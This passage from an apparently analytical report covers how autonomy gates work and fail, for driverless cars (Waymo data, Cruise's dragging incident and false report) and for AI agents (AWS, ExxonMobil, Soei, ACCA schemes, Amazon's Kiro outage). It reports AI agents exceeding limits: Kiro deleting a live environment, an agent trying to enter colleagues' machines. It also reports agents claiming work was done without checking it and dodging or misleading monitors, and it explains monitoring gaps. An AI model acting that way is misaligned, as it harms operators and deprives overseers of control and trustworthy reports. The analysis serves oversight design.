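| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no such event |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

Even for reported crashes, 50,000 miles is far too few to judge a system's safety. At the rate in the table, a human driver would have a 91% chance of covering that distance without a reported crash. A system that crashed ten times as often would still have a 39% chance. A 50,000-mile test can therefore expose a terrible system, but a clean record can't distinguish one that drives as well as a person from one that crashes several times as often.

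The figure of 275 million miles is the minimum because it assumes no deaths. With one fatal crash, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to reach the same bound. Estimating its death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires data from nearly 100 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety through test driving before release, and that regulators would have to use other methods and keep learning after release. California's stages partly do this, since the test miles and the safety case come first and most of the statistical evidence comes from deployment.

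### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, has the most evidence from deployment. In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues analysed 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They used police records to compare the cars' crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas. They adjusted for where Waymo's cars drove most and for injury crashes that people don't report.

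Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. These differences are too large for chance to explain. The comparison is much better than one based on disengagements because injuries are harder to exclude by narrowing a definition, and because the researchers counted crashes regardless of who was at fault.

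The evidence is weakest for the worst outcomes. An 85% reduction in serious crashes means about two where human drivers would have had 13. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 99%, so the cars probably have fewer serious crashes, but how many fewer is unclear. There are too few miles to show whether the cars reduce deaths. The total of 56.7 million is only about a fifth of RAND's figure, and at the 2016 rate, human drivers would have a 54% chance of covering that distance without a death.

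Everyone who wrote the study worked for Waymo, though other researchers can check many of the crashes against federal reports. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober person in a modern car. The study covered city streets but not motorways, and Waymo changed its software many times during those miles. Even so, the study is far stronger evidence than the company could have gathered under a test permit.

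### What Cruise showed the regulators

Waymo's main rival in San Francisco was Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 10 August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

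On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, and she suffered serious injuries.

Pulling over was a safety measure to move a damaged car out of traffic. It did harm here because the software didn't recognise that someone was underneath the car. Fifty thousand test miles would be very unlikely to include such an event, which is one reason a safety case has to consider situations that haven't occurred yet.

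Cruise met the DMV and other agencies the next day and played them a video of the collision. The DMV later said that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. It reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to show the whole video, but that a poor internet connection had probably prevented officials from seeing all of it. Nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees knew about it before the meeting. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, and did not find that staff had planned to deceive regulators at the meetings.

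The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless testing and deployment permits on 24 October, with immediate effect. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver but later faced further penalties.

| Date | Who acted | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty for withholding information |
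| September 2024 | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator | $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine; Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation |
| December 2024 | General Motors | End of funding for the robotaxi business |

Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, which was tiny for a business in which General Motors had invested more than $10 billion. Losing the permits hurt Cruise much more, because it could no longer run its service in San Francisco.

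On 3 October the DMV didn't know what the car had done, so a higher mileage threshold or a stricter pass mark would not have helped. It found out because another agency had the information. A regulator that depends on a company's account of an incident needs an independent way to check it, such as the car's original recordings or a witness.

The 2026 rules fix only part of this problem. A company must send the DMV its full federal crash report, and the DMV can demand more video and sensor data. But the required recording only has to cover the 30 seconds before a collision, and in the Cruise case the missing part came after the collision. The DMV could ask for later footage, but the recording rule doesn't require the company to keep it. Extending the required recording until someone has secured the scene would fix this.

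### Restricting part of a fleet

Cruise halved its fleet in August 2023 at the DMV's request. The new rules let the DMV impose such limits. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the agency can restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds, operating hours and operation in bad weather, or require the company to put a person back in the car.

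These powers make it easier for the DMV to act early. A regulator that can only suspend a whole service may hesitate after a minor incident, because many people would lose their transport. If the cars fail mainly in heavy rain, the DMV can now keep them off the road when it rains and let them run at other times.

The DMV normally gives 15 days' notice before suspending a testing permit and 30 days before suspending or restricting a deployment permit. It can act at once if there is an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. It can also suspend a deployment permit immediately if the company misrepresented safety information. The company can then get a hearing within 21 days of asking for one, but the suspension stays in force in the meantime, so any delay burdens the company instead of other road users.

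The conditions for regaining permission are looser. A company with a suspended deployment permit must explain to the DMV's satisfaction how it has corrected the problem. It doesn't have to drive any more test miles or pass a specified test. After the Cruise collision, for example, the DMV could have insisted on tests with a dummy trapped under the car, but the rules didn't require it to.

The rules also require a company's remote staff to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid a closed area within two minutes of receiving a message. These limits cover the company's response, so a car blocking a fire engine could still take longer to move.

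Police can now report traffic violations too. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* describes how officers in San Bruno stopped a driverless car after an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because there was no driver. Police can now issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. This gives the DMV evidence that doesn't come from the company, although it covers only what officers see.

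### The cost of waiting

Developers of self-driving cars have long argued that strict gates can lead to more deaths by keeping safer cars off the road. The best-known version of this argument is in another RAND report, *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017). It modelled US road deaths over several decades and compared releasing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Earlier release saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios, sometimes hundreds of thousands more, partly because the cars improve faster once they are in use.

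Waymo's record can be used to estimate roughly how delaying driverless cars affects the number of serious crashes. Its cars had about 11 fewer serious crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had, or about one fewer for every 5 million miles. If a new company's cars were as safe as Waymo's, holding back a fleet that would have driven 10 million miles would lead to about two extra serious crashes. But if its cars had twice as many serious crashes as human drivers, the same delay would prevent about two.

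The argument for early release therefore depends on knowing whether the cars are already safer than human drivers. Kalra and Groves assumed that they were, but a regulator has to find out. By Kalra and Paddock's method, showing a death rate 20% below the human average would take about 5 billion miles of driving. Showing a 10% improvement would take even more, so nobody could verify it before release. Regulators can use injuries and less serious crashes as earlier evidence, but only if companies report them fully.

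The mileage requirement itself causes little delay for cars. Preparing a safety case and waiting for approval may well take longer than driving 50,000 miles. At least part of the industry accepts the new rules. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* quotes an industry representative who called them a "clear, workable path" to testing and deployment.

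The objection is stronger for heavy trucks, which must complete 500,000 miles at each stage. California didn't allow them until April. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* reports that many companies based in the state had tested their trucks in places such as Texas, and that at least 26 states have less prescriptive rules. A strict gate in one state may therefore move the risk elsewhere without reducing it. California now counts up to 400,000 miles driven in other states toward the 500,000, if the company submits the same kinds of reports for them.

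The Teamsters union thinks the truck rules are too permissive. Its California branch sued the DMV (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026). Days later, Aurora and Kodiak received the state's first permits to test autonomous trucks (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026).

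## Gates at companies that deploy agents

Most companies that use AI agents in their own work don't need a permit for them, so they decide for themselves how much an agent may do alone. They can copy gates from several published schemes. Amazon's incidents in 2025 and 2026 show what can happen when engineers use agents under access rules written for people.

### Four published schemes

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells software for building and running agents. Its *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* presents a design for a gate that customers could build from AWS products. *Separating Capability from Permission* describes how the oil company ExxonMobil sets an agent's autonomy through a risk review. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) proposes gates for coding agents that depend on whether the agent checked its own work. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous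 Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes ACCA, a scheme in which an agent's authority shrinks or recovers as the evidence supporting that authority changes.

| | AWS | ExxonMobil | Soei | ACCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Four, from read-only to full access | Five, from single tasks on request to running operations within set policies | Five, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it | No fixed levels; separate limits on actions, amounts, delegation and approvals |
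| Measures | Weighted score for accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency | Capability, possible impact, reversibility, accountability | Share of work checked, leaked passwords, traceability of work passed between sessions | Whatever evidence the deployer's policy requires |
| Thresholds | Scores of 46, 76 and 96 to move up, and a separate minimum for safety | None in numbers | No leaked passwords from level 2; at least 95% of "done" claims checked for level 3 | Set by the deployer's policy |
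| Decider | Software, under rules that operators set | People carrying out a risk review | Separate policy software, not yet built | Software, below a ceiling set by the person or company the agent works for |
| Withdrawal | At once, if safety or the total score falls too low or the software detects an injection attack | The company can lower the level, but no set event requires it | Automatic when a measure passes its threshold | Automatic when the evidence no longer supports the authority |
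| Real use | Proposal only | Two deployed systems, without outcome data | Gates only proposed; some measures tried on one developer's sessions | Prototype trading system with a simulated broker |

None of the four comes with evidence that its gate reduced harm.

### A score from 50 actions

Under AWS's design, every agent starts at the lowest tier, where it can only read and list data. It moves up if its score stays above the next tier's threshold throughout a window of 50 actions. A gateway outside the agent's own software checks each tool call and hides the tools that the agent's tier forbids, so the limits don't depend on the agent's judgement. AWS sets the score for entering a tier five points above the score for staying in it, to keep agents from switching back and forth between tiers.

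The enforcement is stronger than the evidence for promotion. Fifty actions without a serious mistake leave a 95% upper bound of 5.8% on the rate of such mistakes, and a busy agent could collect that record in an hour. The actions may also be easier than those the next tier allows. An agent in the lowest tier only reads, so its record doesn't show how well it would handle write actions. The gate that Taneja and Weber describe avoids this problem by keeping a separate record for each kind of action.

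A weighted score also lets strong results in one area offset weak results in another. AWS prevents this for safety by requiring a separate minimum score, without suggesting a value, but it sets no minimum for accuracy. Suppose the accuracy score is the percentage of tasks the agent gets right, and the agent scores 100 on everything else. It would reach the top tier with an accuracy of 84 (0.25 × 84 + 75 = 96) and stay there until its accuracy fell below 64. It could keep full access, with review only afterwards, while getting about a third of its tasks wrong. AWS calls the weights a starting template, so a deployer could add a minimum for accuracy too.

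The design also caps an agent's safety score based on how many of its proposed actions operators reject. If they reject 30%, the score can't exceed 70. But like Taneja and Weber's counter, this rewards an agent for having careless reviewers. If 10% of its proposals are bad, the cap is 90 when operators reject all the bad ones, but 99 when they reject only a tenth of them.

New versions must pass simulated attack tests before release, and a single unauthorised tool call in any test blocks the release. AWS doesn't specify whether a version that passes keeps its predecessor's score. If it does, a new model could start with full access because of an old model's record, even though AWS warns that a model update can make an accurate agent unreliable overnight.

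### Judgement instead of a score

ExxonMobil's reviewers first assess what the whole system can do, which sets the highest level of autonomy it could receive. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they choose a lower one. If the risk is too high even when a person starts every task, the developers have to redesign the system.

*Separating Capability from Permission* gives two examples. One system finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could do this unsupervised, but the company has a person watch it and approve consequential repairs, because a bad repair could corrupt data that other systems use. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks but only gives advice, because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record and a wrong equipment choice is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well.

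These decisions depend on details that a general score would not capture, such as whether anyone can reverse an action. It also matters to assess the whole system. The data system's component agents were more capable together than individually, so assessing each one separately at the gate would have underestimated what the system could do.

Two reviewers could reach different decisions about the same system, and the paper leaves a study of that variation to future work. It also gives no error or incident rates for either system. The examples show that ExxonMobil held both systems one level below their capability, but not whether that was the right level.

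### When the evidence stops applying

The evidence that justified opening any gate can go out of date. ACCA addresses this by checking whether each piece of evidence is still valid and whether it applies to current conditions. If a trading agent passed its tests in calm markets and the market then crashed, the test results would still be valid but would no longer show how the agent will behave. ACCA would then lower the agent's trading limits, require a person's approval or restrict the agent to recommendations, even though neither the agent nor the policy had changed. The agent could later regain its authority, up to the ceiling.

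The scheme also covers queued actions by numbering each state of the agent's authority. If the agent queues an order in state 41 and its limit then falls, creating state 42, the system rejects the old approval when the order reaches the front of the queue. Without this check, an agent that had lost its autonomy could still complete a backlog of actions approved under the old rules.

This works only if someone has recorded which conditions each test depends on. If nobody noted that the trading tests assumed calm markets, the agent would keep the same authority during a crash. The system also has to detect the crash. The prototype met its requirements in tests with a simulated broker, which shows that the mechanism can work as designed in one field, but not that a deployer could list the right conditions for an agent that does varied office work.

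### A Soei gate, step by step

Khan and K S, who work at Intel, studied 45 sessions in which one developer used the coding agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next. In about 23% of the episodes that changed code (95% interval 17% to 36%), the agent handed the work back without checking it after its last edit. Some checks were formal tests, but more often the agent ran the program or opened the page in a browser.

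Their level 2 would let a coding agent edit files and hand them back without a person approving each step. The person would review only work that the agent had not checked or that had failed a check. The table shows the three conditions for this level, with invented requirements and results for a company that tries two models on the same 400 recorded tasks. Each task counts as one code-changing episode.

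| Condition | Meaning | Company's requirement | Current model | Upgraded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified hand-back rate (UHR) | Share of code-changing episodes that end with no check after the last edit | 95% upper bound below 5% | 12 of 400 (3%, upper bound 4.8%) | 36 of 400 (9%) |
| Completion claims | Every "done" has a check behind it or a flag to show that it doesn't | No exceptions | Met | Met |
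| Secret leak rate (SLR) | Passwords and access keys in stored or exported records | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The current model passes, but the upgraded model fails because it checks its work less often, even though it may write better code. Its higher UHR triggers withdrawal, so the agent drops to level 1, where a person approves its edits, until it meets the requirement. If the company runs the tasks before switching models, it can keep the current model at level 2 until the upgraded model passes.

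Sometimes a supplier changes a model without warning, and the company can detect the change only from the agent's live work. Suppose the agent completes 200 code-changing episodes a week, and the company demotes it whenever more than ten of them end unchecked. This rule would catch the upgraded model in its first week about 97% of the time. It would also wrongly demote the current model in about 4% of weeks, or roughly twice a year, so staff would need to know how to restore an agent quickly after a false alarm.

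In the pilot, the agent marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing, 186 of them (58%) without a check to support it. An agent like that could meet the second condition by flagging every such item, but the person would then have to review more than half of the items it marked as complete.

The other two conditions are also weaker than they seem. UHR records whether a check took place, not whether the code works, and the Soei prototype can't yet distinguish a check that passed from one that failed. SLR mostly tests the logging software. The pilot's raw records contained 1,326 entries with strings that looked like passwords or keys, but Soei's log omits such content, so none of them appeared there. An agent that repeatedly included passwords in its messages could therefore still have a perfect SLR score. The company should require checks to pass and count leaks in the agent's raw output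 rather than in the log.

### What Singapore asks of deployers

Singapore's government publishes voluntary guidance for companies in this position. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, reached version 1.5 in May, with an update in June, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Like the ExxonMobil paper, it separates what an agent can reach from how freely it decides, and its levels of human involvement follow those of Feng and colleagues. It asks deployers to:

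- assess the risk before deployment, including whether the agent's actions are reversible, and limit its tools and access to match
- give agents identities and access controls, so that people can trace and control what they do
- define who is responsible for what, both inside the company and among its suppliers
- require a person's approval at important points, such as irreversible actions, and regularly audit whether that oversight works
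- test accuracy, tool use and compliance with policy before deployment, then introduce the agent gradually while monitoring it
- tell users what the agent can do, what data it sees and what they remain responsible for.

The framework's summary of these duties contains no pass marks, so a company could follow it and still have a gate without thresholds. Its most useful addition is the advice to audit the reviewers by tracking how often they override an agent and how long they take to respond. The two figures are much more informative together. Reviewers who reject nothing and answer in two seconds probably aren't reading, but if they study each proposal for two minutes and still reject nothing, the agent may simply be doing well. A company could test directly whether reviewers catch errors by slipping known bad proposals into the queue, as Anthropic did with its testers. AWS's design already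 uses planted cases to test agents.

IMDA also warns companies about losing the skills that agents replace. If a company's staff no longer know how to do the work, it cannot take back an agent's autonomy without stopping that work.

### The December interruption at AWS

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it chose to delete and rebuild the whole environment.

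Amazon replied in February that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It described the event as extremely limited and said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon did not deny in its reply that Kiro made the change. It argued that the engineer's role gave too much access and that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It also told the newspaper that AI's involvement was a coincidence.

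Amazon employees also described another outage, involving the Amazon Q Developer tool. Amazon at first said only that the incident didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service, but later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

The two accounts of the December event are compatible, since the role allowed the deletion and the agent chose it. For the design of a gate, what would have stopped the deletion matters more than what caused it. According to the Financial Times, the engineers didn't need a second person's approval for the change, which AWS would normally have required. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the live systems that customers use. Under either account, this control could have prevented the interruption.

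### The March outages in Amazon's shop

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app failed for nearly six hours, leaving customers unable to complete purchases or see prices. Amazon blamed a faulty software release. On 10 March, engineers in its retail business met to discuss this and other recent outages.

The Financial Times had seen a briefing note for the meeting. According to Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues*, the note described incidents with a "high blast radius" and listed the use of generative AI without fully established safeguards as one factor. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* adds that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change.

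Amazon disputed much of this on its website and said the newspaper had already corrected some of its first report. The table lists the main points.

| Question | Press reports | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the incidents involved AI? | More than one, according to the briefing note | One |
| Did AI-written code cause any of them? | The first report suggested that it caused several | No |
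| What did AI do? | "Gen-AI assisted changes" were a factor | A tool drew bad advice from an outdated internal wiki, and an engineer followed it |
| Did Amazon add approvals for AI-assisted work? | Yes, sign-off by senior engineers | No |

The last disagreement may be partly about wording. The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* relays a Business Insider report that Dave Treadwell, the executive who ran the meeting, announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop. Engineers would have to document those changes more thoroughly and get additional approvals. If that rule applies whether or not the engineer used AI, Amazon did add approvals but didn't single out AI.

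Such a rule would be better than one that applies only to AI-assisted changes, because a reviewer often can't tell whether an engineer used AI, and an engineer in a hurry has a reason not to mention it. In the one incident where Amazon acknowledges a role for AI, an engineer acted on the tool's advice and might not have thought of the change as AI-assisted.

That incident also shows that advice-only deployments, like ExxonMobil's system for field reports, protect a company only if people check the advice before acting on it. Amazon acknowledges that its systems also let one engineer's error spread further than it should have. A hard limit on how far one change can spread would have helped whether the mistake began with a person or a tool.

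### When an agent inherits an employee's permissions

Clubic's *Problème IA ou humain ?* explains that Kiro works with the permissions of whoever starts it. In December it therefore passed the same access check the engineer would have. In a narrow sense, it did not bypass any controls, and Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment.

Companies often give employees more access than they expect them to use. This is usually tolerable, according to *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, because professional judgement, supervision and the prospect of losing their job discourage employees from doing everything their access allows. These restraints don't carry over to an agent that inherits an employee's permissions.

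A small difference in behaviour can make an old access rule much more dangerous. If engineers with an overly broad role do 10,000 tasks a year and choose a destructive repair once in 10,000 tasks, the company can expect one such repair a year. If they use an agent to do 20,000 tasks a year and it chooses a destructive repair once in 2,000 tasks, the company can expect ten. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes with AI tools. But even at the same rate per task, more tasks mean more mistakes, so Amazon would need to publish both the rate and the number of tasks.

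By default, Kiro requests authorisation from the person who started it before it acts. This doesn't replace a colleague's approval, because the person giving permission also wants the task finished.

Giving the agent its own account would help, because the company could then give it fewer permissions than the engineer and see which of them did what. But it could also undermine a rule that each change needs one person to write it and another to review it. If the agent's account counts as the author, the engineer who started the agent could review the change, and no second person would be involved. To prevent this, the company would have to bar anyone who starts an agent from reviewing its work.

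In AWS's design, when one agent delegates to another, the action gets the lower of their two tiers. A company could extend this rule to people, so that an agent gets the lower of its own tier and its user's permissions. A new agent in the lowest tier could then read a live system but not delete it, even when a senior engineer started the session. ExxonMobil's data system passes the user's identity to each tool, so the agent can't exceed the user's access. The system relies on human approval to restrict the agent further.

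Amazon's new peer review would fill the gap only if the colleague reviews the action itself. If the colleague approves access at 9:00 and the agent decides at 9:20 to delete an environment, the review comes too early to catch the mistake. An engineer who asks for access usually knows what they will do with it, but an agent may not decide until it has started work.

### Targets for AI use and time for review

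Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked how many did, according to Clubic, citing the Financial Times. Several employees told the newspaper that they doubted the tools were useful, given the risk of mistakes. Clubic suggests that pressure to meet the target may explain why engineers used Kiro on live systems with broad permissions.

That is possible, but the evidence for it is weak. No source shows that the engineers in the December case were trying to meet a target. A developer could also meet this target by asking a tool one question a week, which requires no access to live systems. A target for the number of changes or the share of code written by AI would put more pressure on review, because time spent checking changes would slow progress towards the target.

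Reviewers' workload is a more direct concern. Suppose ten junior engineers each submit five changes a week, and two senior engineers split the reviews, which take half an hour each. Each senior engineer spends 12.5 hours a week on reviews. If AI raises output to eight changes per junior engineer and one senior engineer leaves, the other has 40 hours of reviews a week and could keep up only by reading faster. Sign-off would still cover 100% of changes, but it would probably catch fewer mistakes.

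Amazon has faced this kind of pressure both from encouraging engineers to use tools meant to speed up coding and from cutting its workforce. It laid off more than 30,000 people between October 2025 and March 2026, according to PC Gamer. Engineers reported dealing with more urgent incidents. Amazon denies that the job cuts contributed to the outages, and the public evidence isn't enough to determine whether they did.

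In October 2026 Amazon revised its guideline for software engineers to emphasise outcomes over the choice of tools, a change announced in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) described the change as putting results for customers ahead of how much engineers use AI. This should reduce the pressure to use AI for its own sake, though its effect on review depends on which outcomes managers count. If they count new features but not outages, engineers will still have a reason to hurry through reviews.

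Amazon could test whether its targets for AI use affected review by comparing teams under different amounts of pressure to meet them. It would need to know how long reviewers spent on each change, how often they rejected changes, and how often approved changes later caused faults. If review times fell and faults rose most in the teams under the greatest pressure, and differences in workload didn't explain this, that would be good evidence that the targets had weakened the gate.

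## How the gates compare, and how they fail or are gamed

The table compares the main cases. Its fourth column asks whether anyone published a required result before making the decision.

| Case | Autonomy granted | Criterion | Public threshold, set beforehand? | Who supplied the evidence | Who decided | Ever withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Limited internal use on long tasks | New safeguards catch more in a replay of past failures | No | OpenAI | OpenAI | Yes, before the replay |
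| OpenAI's frontier training | Training and tests in which agents use tools | Repairs and new controls are in place | Conditions, but no required results | OpenAI, with some outside review | OpenAI | Yes, several times |
| Anthropic's RSP | Training and release of more capable models | Until February 2026, adequate safeguards; since then, neither duty to delay applies | Yes, but Anthropic can change it | Anthropic, with some outside review | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not under the policy |
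| Claude Code's auto mode | Commands without a person's approval | At least as safe as an average user answering prompts | A comparison, with no limit on harm | Anthropic and testers it hired | Anthropic for the default; users and employers for their own sessions | No |
| Doctronic in Utah | Renewals without a doctor's prior approval | 250 patients and "consistent safety" | The count, but no error rate | Doctronic and doctors working with it | State officials | Not yet granted |
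| Driverless cars in California | Driving with nobody at the wheel | 50,000 test miles and a safety case | The mileage, but no crash rate | The manufacturer | The DMV | Yes, from Cruise, under earlier rules |
| Amazon's coding agents | Changes to live systems | The engineer's own access rights | No gate for the agent | Nobody | The engineer who started the agent | Partly; Amazon added peer review |

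None of these gates has a published limit on how often the system may fail, though Utah later set one for Nolla's acne app. Almost every withdrawal followed an incident. The main exception was OpenAI's restriction of internal work on Astra in August, which followed a finding about the model's capabilities.

### Gates set by companies, users and the law

OpenAI and Anthropic can act quickly on their own gates because they have the most information and need nobody's permission to pause. But each company also collects the evidence, judges it and can change the rule. Outside evaluators only partly solve this problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic has chosen Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Other evaluators have argued in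 an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have significant other business with the companies they assess.

A user who sets the gate knows what is at stake in a project but sees too few actions to judge rare failures. If one action in 20,000 is dangerous, a developer whose agent takes 400 actions a week will see about one dangerous action a year. Several months without one would reveal little about whether auto mode is safe. Anthropic can learn much more from all its users together, so it has more responsibility for the default.

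Legal enforcement mainly strengthens the power to refuse or withdraw permission. California's DMV could take away Cruise's permits without the company's consent, and Cruise later paid a criminal fine for a false report to a federal agency. But the law doesn't guarantee a strict criterion or independent evidence. Utah's agreement is binding but contains no error rate, and the DMV learned about the dragging in the Cruise case only because another agency had the information.

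A gate must be able to stop something, no matter who sets it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a gate which can't change what the system does only records that somebody agreed. By that standard, a California permit is a gate because a car may not drive without it, but a goal in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is not, since missing it doesn't stop anything.

### Seven ways to pass without reducing risk

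Suppose the shop from the first section wants to raise the amount its agents can refund without approval from £50 to £200. The manager will allow this once the shop has "99% of agent actions monitored and no serious incident for 30 days". The shop could meet this criterion in at least seven ways without making a bad refund any less likely.

The manager could raise coverage by leaving some routes out of the total. If the monitor reads 97,000 of 100,000 actions and the other 3,000 go through an old payment system, the manager can declare that system out of scope because the shop will soon replace it. Coverage rises to 100%, but refunds through the old system still go out unread. OpenAI's 99.9% figure in March left out evaluations, where the July breach began. There were also gaps within the stated scope. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios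 agentes* (2026), METR and Redwood Research found that some coding traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed for months, and that an agent could postpone monitoring indefinitely by never returning control to the user.

The shop could also count an action as monitored when a log of it exists, even if nobody reads the log or responds to alerts. OpenAI, for example, monitors all internal Codex traffic but has switched off urgent alerts for it. Poor monitoring also makes the second half of the criterion easier to meet. Suppose serious incidents happen independently, four times a month on average. If the shop detects 90% of them, it has about a 3% chance of recording a month with no serious incidents, but if it detects only 10%, the chance rises to 67%.

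The manager could relabel a "serious" incident as minor. For example, they could call a £5,000 refund to the wrong customer minor because the bank happened to reject it. OpenAI gave a low severity rating to an agent's failed attempt to enter other employees' machines, without explaining whether it was rating the outcome or the attempt.

Any 30 days will do, so the shop could wait for a quiet month. Even with 11 serious incidents in a year, it would be certain to pass at some point, because the other 354 days would fall into 12 gaps averaging 29.5 days, and at least one gap would have to last 30 days or more. A quiet month may also contain very little work. OpenAI reported several weeks without serious circumvention after it restored access to its long-running model, but it didn't report how much work the model did in that time.

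The clean month might have been recorded with an older model. Doctronic's patient count doesn't restart when its system changes, nor does California's mileage count after a software update. The monitor's record can also go out of date as models gain control over what their reasoning reveals. In one incident with Anthropic's Mythos 5, METR found that a monitor flagged about half of the actions when it couldn't see the model's reasoning and hardly any when it could, according to Diario TI. Plausible reasoning may have misled the monitor, so a detection rate measured on one model might not hold for a more persuasive one.

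A standing waiver has much the same effect as leaving out a route, but it can look temporary for years. If ten teams each have a waiver for 0.5% of the shop's actions, and the shop counts waived actions as compliant, 5% of its activity can go unmonitored while reported coverage stays at 99% or more. Anthropic in effect had a standing waiver when it ran some contractor traffic without its biological classifiers for eleven months, although nobody had knowingly granted one.

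Finally, the manager could rewrite the rule. Anthropic replaced its threshold for automating entry-level research two weeks after saying that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out. OpenAI began revising its safety framework in August, during a pause in training, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Either change may have been an improvement, but when a company changes a rule while a decision is pending, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has corrected the rule or avoided it.

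### Deliberate gaming and honest error

Most of these examples look like honest errors or debatable judgements. OpenAI left evaluations unmonitored because it considered other work riskier, and Anthropic didn't know about the gap in its contractor traffic. Cruise is the clearest case of deception, because it admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation.

Clear definitions and an independent count of activity will fix many honest errors. But someone who wants to mislead can work around a definition, so preventing deliberate gaming takes audits, penalties and a decision-maker who gains nothing from opening the gate.

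The pattern of corrections can help distinguish honest changes from gaming. Honest disagreements about severity should move some ratings up and others down. If the shop changes ten ratings in the week before a decision and all ten go down, chance is a poor explanation, since the probability is about 1 in 1,000 (0.5^10) if each rating is equally likely to move either way. There could still be an innocent reason, such as a policy of rating every new incident as serious until someone investigates.

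This test works less well for coverage, because honest errors tend to make the coverage figure too high. For example, staff may forget that an old payment system exists and leave it out of the total.

The agent can also distort the figures. In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, the computer scientist Chetan Arora lists four behaviours that monitoring is likely to miss: slow and persistent attempts, coordination between agents, an agent editing its own logs, and the use of an approved tool for an unintended purpose. The shop can prevent agents from editing logs by storing them where agents can't write. Misuse of an approved tool is harder to catch because each action looks like permitted work.

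### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens. The last column applies them to the shop.

| Variant | How the measure and the goal separate | At the shop |
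|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also selects for luck | If half the variation in agents' test scores is noise, an agent 10 points above average is probably only about 5 points better |
| Extremal | A relationship that holds for ordinary values fails at extreme ones | Most traffic is routine, but the last 1% to be covered runs through old systems and unusual tools |
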